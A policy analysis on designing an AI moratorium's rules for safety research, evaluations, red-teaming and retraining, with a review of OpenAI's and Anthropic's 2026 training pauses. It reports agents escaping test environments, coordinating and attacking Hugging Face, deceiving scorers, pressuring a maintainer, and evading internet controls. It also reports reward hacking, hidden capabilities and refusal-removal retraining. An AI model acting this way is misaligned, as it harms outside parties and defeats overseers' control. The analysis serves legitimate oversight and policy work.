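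Most safety research would therefore depend on the division putting it in the controlled class or deciding that it falls outside the five categories. The division could also answer researchers' questions about the boundary, redefine the categories and move work between the two classes. The article gives no criteria for choosing between the controlled and banned classes. An official who thought any new RL method was too dangerous could ban the one that corrects faults in fewer attempts, and a less cautious successor could allow it.

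The ban on teaching and publishing would face legal obstacles in the United States. The article's notes cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this "born secret" doctrine violates the First Amendment. The revised act of 1954 is a more useful precedent for drafters. It kept the general restriction but allowed the government to share some of the secret material with private companies, under conditions, so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop.

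### Safety research that also improves products

Even if an inspector could be certain that a project's only purpose was safety, the project might still produce a more capable model. Learning from human feedback is the best-known case. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. They wanted a way to teach goals that nobody could write down as a formula, which is a basic problem in AI safety.

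OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. ChatGPT came out later that year. A rule that exempted the 2017 research because of its purpose would have allowed work on one of the techniques that made chatbots a mass product.

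Methods for supervising AI have the same double use. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find errors in code, because people will need help checking the work of models that program better than they do. On code with naturally occurring model errors, reviewers preferred the trained critic's comments to those of human critics 63% of the time. But programmers would also pay for a tool that finds bugs, and a developer can use a good critic to score a model's attempts in RL and train it to program better.

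Interpretability research can lead to new model designs, though it seems safer because its researchers only study a model. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used two small tasks from research into how transformers pick up patterns from earlier text to design a network that needs less computation on long texts. Transformers remain dominant, so the practical effect was limited. Article VIII would probably restrict a similar design today, but it might not restrict the interpretability research behind it.

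*The Checklist*, a 2024 post by an Anthropic researcher, argues that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, and that "staying close to the frontier is perhaps our top priority" in the period before AI transforms the economy. This argument is reasonable for a company in a race, but it makes a large pretraining run a means to safety. A purpose test that accepted it would permit the training that a moratorium is meant to stop.

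In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three requirements for developing advanced AI safely, which are safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A project can add to safety progress while weakening restraint. Because a moratorium is a form of restraint, the drafter should ask how much a project would weaken it, even when everyone accepts that the project makes models safer.

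#### Whether safety scores rise with capability

Developers could offer better scores on safety benchmarks as proof that their work serves a safety purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score, which combined their results on standard capability tests. For popular tests of truthfulness, ethical knowledge and quality of conversation, the correlation was around 0.8, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models identically. A company could therefore improve on these tests just by building a stronger model. Stronger models usually scored as more dangerous on tests of knowledge that would help someone make weapons. The paper proposed that only work toward goals measurably separable from general capability should count as safety research.

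Benchmark designers have tried to separate safety gains from capability gains. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) elicits a model's beliefs, then tests whether its statements match them when it is pressured to lie. Across 30 models, the larger ones had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. A higher score on this test would be some evidence of a safety gain that did not come from capability alone.

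Still, these correlations compare different models, while a moratorium would concern successive versions of one model. In the Qwen3 family that Latif and colleagues tested, safety broadly improved with size, but in Huang and colleagues' comparison, reasoning training made a Qwen model much better at maths and science and far less safe. An inspector who knew only that a run had improved a model's safety score could not infer its effect on capability, so a purpose test can't replace the comparison with the reference model.

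### One repair under four rules

Tech Trenches describes running coding agents every day under a file of rules. One agent ignored a rule written in capitals and twice pushed code to a remote server. A developer whose agent did this to many customers would want to fix the agent during a moratorium.

The simplest fix is a program that blocks the push command regardless of what the agent decides. It doesn't alter the weights, so it wouldn't need an exemption. But many instructions don't correspond to a single command. "Do not change how we calculate invoices" covers thousands of possible edits, and no filter will catch them all, so the developer uses RL instead.

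It builds a large set of simulated programming jobs, each with a rule attached. One program tests whether the agent's code works, and another checks whether the agent broke the rule. Rewarding obedience alone would teach the agent to do nothing, since an agent that never edits a file never edits the wrong one. The developer therefore rewards working code produced within the rules:

R = s × c

where s is 1 if the code works and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the agent kept to the rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the agent finishes half the jobs and keeps to the rule in 90% of them, and that the two are independent. Its average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perfect obedience would raise that to 0.50. Finishing 60% of the jobs, with no improvement in obedience, would raise it to 0.54. The developer sincerely wants an obedient agent, yet the scoring rewards a modest gain in programming more than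 a complete cure.

The developer can largely solve this by using only jobs that the reference model almost always finishes. Then s is already close to 1, and the agent can raise its reward from 0.90 to 1.00 only by obeying. But agents may break rules mostly when a job is going badly, and training on easy jobs would not show them what to do then. The developer could include hard jobs and also reward the agent for stopping and reporting that it can't finish within the rules, but then the agent might learn to give up too soon.

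#### A closed list of permitted projects

A treaty could list the projects that developers may carry out and forbid all others. If an entry read "RL to improve instruction-following", both versions of the run would qualify, including the one that mostly teaches programming. The entry would have to describe the jobs and the scoring. For example, it could allow RL on jobs that the reference model completes in at least 95% of attempts, with no extra reward for better code. An inspector could check this by running the reference model on a random sample of the jobs, without judging anyone's intentions.

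The drawback is that a list is rigid. Nobody would have included "stop a swarm of agents from attacking another company" before July 2026, and no entry would cover the developer with a fault that appears only in hard jobs. The list would need regular additions, and companies would lobby for broad ones.

#### Approval by a panel

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a responsible third party should sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any to improve capabilities rapidly. This approval would also assure each company that its rivals were behaving responsibly. Such a third party could approve the version with hard jobs on condition that evaluators tested the agent's programming ability halfway through, which is flexibility that a list can't offer.

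American biologists came under such an arrangement in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten of them, *The New York Times* reported when the pause ended in 2017. Most of the scientists could probably have claimed a public-health purpose, so officials could not have used purpose alone to decide which projects to stop. They had to consider the expected effect on the virus and how urgently the country needed the results.

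AI developers would send a panel many more requests. Finding one good repair can take dozens of trial runs, as it did for Chen and colleagues. If the panel had to approve each run separately, this search would stop, so it would have to approve whole projects and limit what their runs could do. It would also need members who understand RL, and many of those people work for the companies that apply. During the review, the faulty agent would stay in service with whatever filter the developer had built.

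#### Publishing the results

If companies published their records, outsiders could dispute a company's classification afterward. For the coding agent, the developer could publish the agent's obedience and programming scores before and after the run, along with the share of jobs that the reference model could already do. If programming had improved by eight points and obedience by two, it would be hard to defend calling the run a repair. A company under a waiting period could similarly publish a log of the jobs that used its new model, which Tech Trenches finds missing from Anthropic's rule.

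Publishing the method would be different, because a technique that teaches an agent to obey in half as many attempts would help every other developer train its own agents, and not only for safety. Article VIII would prohibit publication if the division classed the technique as banned. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November report. A duty to publish would have to list test scores and logs in advance, so that a company couldn't decide for itself that they were too sensitive.

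#### Outside judgement of hard cases

Developers could make ordinary decisions themselves and refer doubtful ones to an outsider, which is close to what Amodei has suggested for the safety exemption. An outside evaluator already based at the company could review the coding jobs in a day, while a panel might take a month. There would be little to decide if the run used only easy jobs, but if it included hard ones, the evaluator could ask how the developer would have designed the run if it didn't care about programming ability, and whether the method would teach a different skill equally well. If it would, the technique is probably general, and the developer should expect limits on using it elsewhere.

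Evaluators at different companies might give different answers to the same question, so they would need to share their rulings. MIRI's Research Controls division, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundary, could do that job. Outside judges also depend on access to the company, and Mowshowitz thinks the companies have so far fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

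The larger weakness is that the company chooses which cases to refer. A developer that sincerely regards the first version of its coding run as safety training would see no reason to refer it. To catch that mistake, evaluators would have to randomly sample runs the company had approved on its own and check what the scoring actually rewarded.

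## Rules for capability evaluation and red-teaming

A moratorium has to permit testing, at least so that evaluators can enforce its limits and developers can find faults to repair. But developers can train on the tasks and transcripts that tests produce, and some tests involve training the model before measuring it. Tests can also do harm directly. In July 2026, agents in two evaluations acted against outsiders on the live internet.

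### Four kinds of test

In a question-and-answer test, evaluators send the model a fixed list of questions and mark the answers. In a long-task test, they give it a computer, some tools and a goal, such as adding a feature to a program, and let it work for minutes or hours before a scoring program inspects the result. Red-teamers record the requests that defeat the model's refusals or filters. In a retraining test, evaluators train a copy of the model to remove its refusals or to practise the skill being tested, then test the copy.

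| Test | Does it change the weights? | Material it produces | How a developer could train on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | No | Questions with correct answers | Fine-tune on worked answers |
| Long tasks with tools | No | Tasks, scoring programs, transcripts | Run RL on the tasks; fine-tune on successful transcripts |
| Red-teaming | No | Requests that defeated a safeguard | Fine-tune the model to refuse them, or to comply |
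| Retraining tests | Yes, in a copy | The same kinds of material, plus a copy that may be more capable | Put the copy into service, or use it to write training data |

A rule that permitted all work on fixed weights would therefore permit three of these tests and ignore what happens to their results.

### From test set to training run

A long-task test needs a task, a computer environment in which the model can attempt it, and a program that scores the attempt. Reinforcement learning needs the same three things, so a developer can turn the test into training just by running each task several times and using the scores to adjust the weights.

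Researchers have already extended the format of SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, to large-scale RL training. The test gives a model a real software project with a reported fault, then automatically checks the repaired code. *SETA* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents, names three such projects and does something similar for command-line tasks.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, measured how much capability such training can add. They work for Surge AI, a data vendor, and used 1,700 of the company's expert-written tasks. A thousand had the format of SWE-bench, and the rest resembled Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. None came from a benchmark in the study. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights (32 billion active), by going through the tasks about once on 64 chips. The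 score for each attempt was

R = g × (checks passed ÷ checks requested)

where g is 0 if the agent broke something that had worked before, and 1 otherwise.

The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks are much longer than any in the training set, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark only once and took two of the starting scores from public sources. Their employer also benefits from the result. Still, the pooled gain was much larger than chance would explain.

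The run was also small, with about 13,800 attempts of at most 262,144 tokens each. At eight operations per active weight per token, the total is at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft.

Scores that give partial credit are especially useful for training. If a model tries a task eight times and the scorer records only pass or fail, the developer can't learn anything when all eight attempts fail. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens 66% of the time for a task the model solves 5% of the time. Partial credit shows which of the failures came closest. Evaluators also want partial credit because it can help them detect smaller differences between a patched model and its reference, so a more precise test is often better training material too.

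A second way to train on a test is to fine-tune a model on transcripts of another model's successful attempts. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) fine-tuned an open model on 491 successful transcripts from stronger models, which raised its score on a version of SWE-bench from 7.0% to 20.6%. *SWE-smith* (2025) collected 17,906 attempts, of which 36% succeeded, and kept 5,016 of the successful ones after limiting each task to three transcripts. A model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on these, solved 40.2% of the tasks in the same version of SWE-bench.

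SWE-Gym also reports that its model's score fell after training on 868 of the model's own successful transcripts. Transcripts therefore seem most useful for training a weaker model than the one that produced them. If a moratorium capped each model at its own capability level, a long-task test of a company's best model would produce thousands of examples for improving all the company's other models. An outside evaluator that tested several companies' models would have such examples from each company.

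### Why some tests have to retrain the model

Forbidding evaluators to change any weights would be the simplest way to keep testing separate from training, but they would then underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, examined this problem at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Developers had usually tested open models as released, but a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so the OpenAI team did the same.

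The researchers began with RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment it kept its general ability. They then trained it separately for biology, with a web browser and expert data, and for hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions. The biology data included several public question sets written as tests. They held out the professional-level hacking puzzles for the final measurement, and reported no scores for the trained model on the school and college puzzles because it had been trained on them.

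In one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. Training the model on hacking made almost no difference, because it had never refused those tasks and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Evaluators can't tell beforehand how much retraining will improve a model's performance, so they have to do it.

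OpenAI argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open model should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. The retrained gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every test, which contributed to the decision to release it. The same argument applies to secret weights, since anyone who steals them can retrain them.

Retraining also brings out a model's hidden abilities, as Greenblatt and colleagues showed with the password-locked models. For tasks that required a long answer, they often needed only one good example, and the training could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. When they had no good examples but could recognise good answers, simple RL often worked. Retraining is less reliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples, which is more likely with frontier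 models.

One example can't teach a model to program, so a large gain from training on one suggests that the model already had the ability. After training on 1,700 tasks, the ability may be new. Evaluators don't need to distinguish these cases to estimate what someone who stole the model could do with it. They do need to when testing whether a patch made the model more capable, so the reference model needs the same retraining.

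### Conditions for permitted tests

A moratorium could allow retraining tests if the retrained model is used only for the test. The developer would keep each retrained copy on separate, access-controlled machines, where a short list of named people could run it for that evaluation but not to write code, generate data or do research. These controls would require some chips and staff. Thieves would also have more reason to steal the copy than the original, because the evaluators have removed its refusals.

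Deleting the copy afterwards removes that risk, but evaluators can then no longer use it to check a disputed result. They would have to train another copy, which might behave slightly differently. The treaty could give both sides a fixed period to contest the result, and require the copy to be encrypted during that period and then deleted. The developer would keep the training data and code so that evaluators could repeat the test later.

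The ban on reusing test material needs an exception for red-teaming, because red-teamers collect successful attacks so that developers can train models to resist them. If they find 1,000 attacks, they could hand over 500 for safety retraining and withhold the rest to check whether the retrained model resists attacks it hasn't seen. For capability tests, the evaluators could give the developer scores and a short description of each failure, but no tasks, scoring programs or transcripts. This would make faults harder to repair, and the developer would sometimes have to build its own examples of a problem the evaluators had already documented, while no rule could stop its staff from remembering what they learned.

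#### A compute allowance

Setting one compute allowance for every retraining test would be difficult. An allowance of 10^22 FLOP would cover ten runs the size of Surge AI's. However, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Weibo's figures for its small maths model, $1 million pays for 500,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at a quarter of full speed, they would perform about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft. The draft could exempt such a run as a safety evaluation, but somebody would have to apply.

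Evaluators could use the large allowance only rarely, because the reference models do not change during a moratorium and one compute-intensive test of each would remain useful until attackers had better retraining methods. After an ordinary patch, a much smaller run could check whether anything had changed. The testing allowance should also be separate from the one for repairs. If they were combined, a developer could save compute for its products by testing less.

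#### Outside evaluators and their access

A developer that runs its own retraining test decides how hard to try and has an interest in a low score. The treaty or regulator could therefore name an outside evaluator for each test. At present, outside evaluators often get too little access to run such tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes see the model's reasoning. Grey-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal signals. White-box evaluators can examine all of its internal activity and choose what the training rewards.

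A retraining test therefore requires at least grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update. Black-box tests would show whether a patch had damaged a model's refusals, but could miss an ability the patched model was hiding.

More access gives evaluators more ways to misuse models or leak secrets. An evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to carry out a cyberattack, or pass technical knowledge from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can control most of these risks. For example, evaluators could submit their training data through an interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer could also log evaluators' activity and give them accounts that expire.

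Evaluators need time as well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. During a moratorium, a developer would have no new frontier model to rush to market, so it could more easily give evaluators a month. An urgent patch would be an exception, since the faulty model might stay in service until the tests ended.

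The evaluator also has to be independent of the company it tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators disclose their financial ties, wait for a period before moving between industry and auditing jobs, and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient evaluator. Companies could let evaluators in without waiting for a treaty. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, notes that embedding evaluators requires no coordination among competitors. An agreement among the companies to limit development, by contrast, might break antitrust law.

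### Two tests that reached the outside world

None of these conditions would stop a model from doing harm while evaluators are testing it. In the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. It ran the agents in an environment that was meant to be isolated, but they got out.

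According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI learned about a week later that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

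OpenAI at first thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The outside investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Task difficulty seems to have mattered, since Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%, some of which may have been impossible.

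The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

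AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters, as evaluators commonly do. Some tasks contained errors that made the agents believe there was no legitimate solution, though some agents also misbehaved when one was available. The actions began on July 25. AISI noticed them on July 28 through its general security monitoring and stopped all the runs within an hour. It cautions that these were few events under unusual conditions, and it can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

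### Containment as a condition of testing

AISI is the sort of outside evaluator that a treaty might name, so requiring independent testing would not be enough. A moratorium should make permission to run long tasks depend on containment, whoever runs them.

AISI is changing its own practice in ways that a treaty could copy. Evaluators will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Purpose-built monitors will watch each run and be able to block actions outside its scope. Staff will also check that the agents can solve each task in the intended way. Testing without internet access may, however, understate what the model could help a human attacker do, since the attacker can use the internet. Evaluators could allow only the sites the task requires, but somebody has to draw up and maintain a list for each test.

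The filters may be easier to deal with. Evaluators turn them off because they block the model's actions, but a filter can raise an alarm without blocking anything. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident that its product guardrails would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If OpenAI had run them in alarm-only mode, with someone required to respond, it could have measured the models' full ability and still found out about the attack much earlier.

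The rules should specify what happens after an alarm. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop the test, and they kept it running. Under a stricter rule, the run would stop automatically and a named official would have to approve the restart. With many agents working for days, false alarms would waste a lot of computation, so evaluators would need to save each run's state and resume from there.

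Task difficulty is a harder problem. Evaluators need tasks that the reference model usually fails, and both incidents suggest that agents are more likely to break the rules when a task seems impossible. It would help to check that every task has a legitimate solution and to give the agent an approved way to report that it can't finish, but neither measure would have prevented all of AISI's cases.

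Evaluators would also need to keep their records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack, relying on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. A rule requiring evaluators to delete everything after a test would have destroyed that evidence. The duty to delete should therefore cover retrained weights but not transcripts, which should be stored where developers can't use them for training.

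Containment should be as strict as the test requires. A model that only answers questions needs little more than ordinary security. The strictest rules should apply when evaluators retrain a copy of the model to remove its refusals, then give it tools and tasks at the limit of its ability. This setup comes closest to what someone who stole the model would have, but it lacks several of the safeguards that might stop the model from doing harm, so evaluators should run it without an internet connection.

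## What OpenAI and Anthropic kept running during their 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended parts of their training and testing in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents with Claude models. These pauses are the nearest thing to a practical test of which work developers stop and which they continue. They are an imperfect guide to a moratorium, because no law required them and neither company was trying to hold its models at a fixed level of capability.

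### OpenAI in July and August

When OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, it first restricted how researchers used finished models. Frontier models in its research clusters could no longer execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to execute code, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and then reviewed the suspended workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed more changes first.

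OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, using the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with its own attacks and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

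On August 7, OpenAI added a second reason for caution, early evidence that its then-unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and told the government it planned to delay the release. A White House official called this voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

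From then on, any work involving Astra had to meet OpenAI's strictest security requirements, as did hacking-related work on any other model. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secured environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first but announced no exemption for it. That makes sense, because a safety test that gives an agent tools can go wrong in the same way as any other test.

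OpenAI also required closer monitoring for RL and evaluations that use tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let an evaluation continue after a warning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the runs it monitors.

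OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large RL run restarted on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but that OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Safety training on Astra had continued during the pause. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and in tests with jailbreaks Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these are different models, the figures don't isolate the effect of the new training. OpenAI also didn't publish before-and-after scores showing whether the training changed Astra's capabilities.

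### Eleven days in September

On September 20, by OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In August, the company had relied on smaller evaluations to gather evidence about its models, but this time it suspended evaluation too, presumably because an agent under evaluation can find the same gap in a network as an agent in training.

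OpenAI's halt covered only its most capable models, and customers could still use the company's products. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from Le Recul, a small French site that checks AI companies' claims, reports that OpenAI put a new model online four days after announcing the halt, and that it was in the Critical class for hacking. If so, OpenAI could still release models it had already trained.

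OpenAI also kept some agents running during the halt because it needed them to test its defences. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape their environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune doesn't name the models behind these agents. They may have been weaker than the paused models, in which case the tests would have revealed less about what the stronger models could do.

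OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, by its count 11 days after the pause began. The original announcement covered training in general, but the statement about resuming mentions only RL and internal use, so it isn't clear whether the halt interrupted any pretraining.

A few days before training resumed, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between the two kinds of behaviour, similar to the one in the coding-agent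 example.

OpenAI decided to concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expects to be more capable, so it had little reason to spend months repairing GPT-6.1 Astra for release. Under a moratorium it could not leave the repair to a successor, and would have to retrain Astra or keep using the older model. The 2026 pauses are therefore limited evidence of how developers would maintain a model they had to keep for years.

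### Anthropic's evaluations and RL environments

In late July, Anthropic stopped outside organisations' hacking evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to more isolated environments.

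By August 31, both kinds of evaluation had resumed. Outside evaluators first had to accept conditions, including no internet access by default, continuous monitoring and a check that each task has a solution.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for pre-release models for several weeks. A large training run uses many RL environments, each made up of tasks, software and scoring, so Anthropic could stop some and leave others running. It had to modify the classifier for the RL environments because a model that trains under a monitor may learn to evade it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review and others a better classifier.

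Anthropic had already interrupted training in February, when it discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. The company returned to a copy of the model saved before the problem began and changed the environments. This method is attractive for a moratorium because the earlier copy has had less training, but it works only if the fault appeared recently and the developer kept a copy from before.

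In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Its staff were building environments faster than they could check them, and it had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide that reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. It believes such faults contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. But replacing a broken programming task with a working one would probably also improve the model's programming, so a moratorium could not assume that every such repair leaves capabilities unchanged.

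Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or could cheat on, then tested it in simulations of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models did. Another language model simulated the results of every tool the trained model used, so there was no real system to attack. A careless rule, such as a ban on all RL or on training frontier models to misbehave, would have stopped this experiment.

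### The delay to pretraining

In its last pause of the year, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times, it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic wanted better protection for its weights and more time for alignment work, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

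Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. During the delay, the company also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. In the spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work.

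Smaller-scale pretraining research, which developers use to make the next large run more effective, continued during the delay. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. Johnson quotes two other restrictions that Amodei described in the essay announcing the delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, and had limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Unlike the pretraining delay, which affects only a future model, these restrictions apply to finished models.

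### The pauses side by side

| Work | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July–August | Anthropic, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No stop announced | Stopped for the most capable models, on a plain reading | No stop announced | Next model postponed to January or later; smaller research continued |
| RL | Two-week stop for models intended for deployment; largest run on hold until August 28; smaller runs continued | Stopped for the most capable models | Higher-risk environments stopped for several weeks | No stop announced |
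| Evaluation | Smaller tests continued; hacking and Astra tests needed secured environments | Stopped for the most capable models | Hacking tests of pre-release models stopped | No stop announced |
| Internal use with tools | Stopped, then restored job by job | Stopped for the most capable models | Continued with more monitoring | Limited for one frontier model |
| Safety and security work | First to move to secured environments | Agents tested the defences | New classifiers; experiments on misbehaviour | More than 100 extra staff |
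| Products for customers | Continued | Continued, but OpenAI dropped one release | Continued | Continued, with some releases delayed |

### Sorting work by danger and size

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the summer's events, argues that neither company came close to a full pause, and that each stopped the parts of its work it couldn't trust until it had precautions in place. Much depended on whether a job could execute code, could reach the internet or had any connection with hacking. A model could keep training in one environment while another environment stayed closed.

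Size mattered too, since OpenAI held back its largest RL run and Anthropic held back its next pretraining run. But OpenAI restarted the large run while some smaller ones were still on hold, so the condition of the environment could matter more than the size of the run. OpenAI published no FLOP figure for the large run or the smaller ones, and an inspector would need one to turn "smaller-scale" into a rule.

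In these decisions, the companies considered capability mainly in terms of what a model could already do. OpenAI applied its monitoring to models at or above Sol's level and its strictest security to Astra. Enforcing a moratorium requires knowing how much a piece of work would add to a model's capabilities, but neither company announced that it would compare a model's scores before and after a run as a condition of restarting. Anthropic's 14-day rule refers to research that improves capabilities, but it restricts only the use of models that have finished training.

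The two ways of sorting can give opposite results. RL on maths problems needs no internet access and, if the model writes out its solutions, no tools, so a company worried about escaping agents has little reason to stop it. Yet such training gave DeepSeek's R1-Zero its large gain in maths. A hacking evaluation may leave the deployed weights unchanged, but it was among the first things Anthropic stopped. A drafter who copied the companies' practice would permit some of the work a moratorium is supposed to prevent and delay some of the testing it depends on. The security conditions are still worth copying if paired with a separate limit on capability.

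The companies' approach suits their aim of continuing to develop models once the safeguards are ready. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and she called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that there is no assurance either company will take enough time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies are slowing or pausing some things, but neither is stopping.

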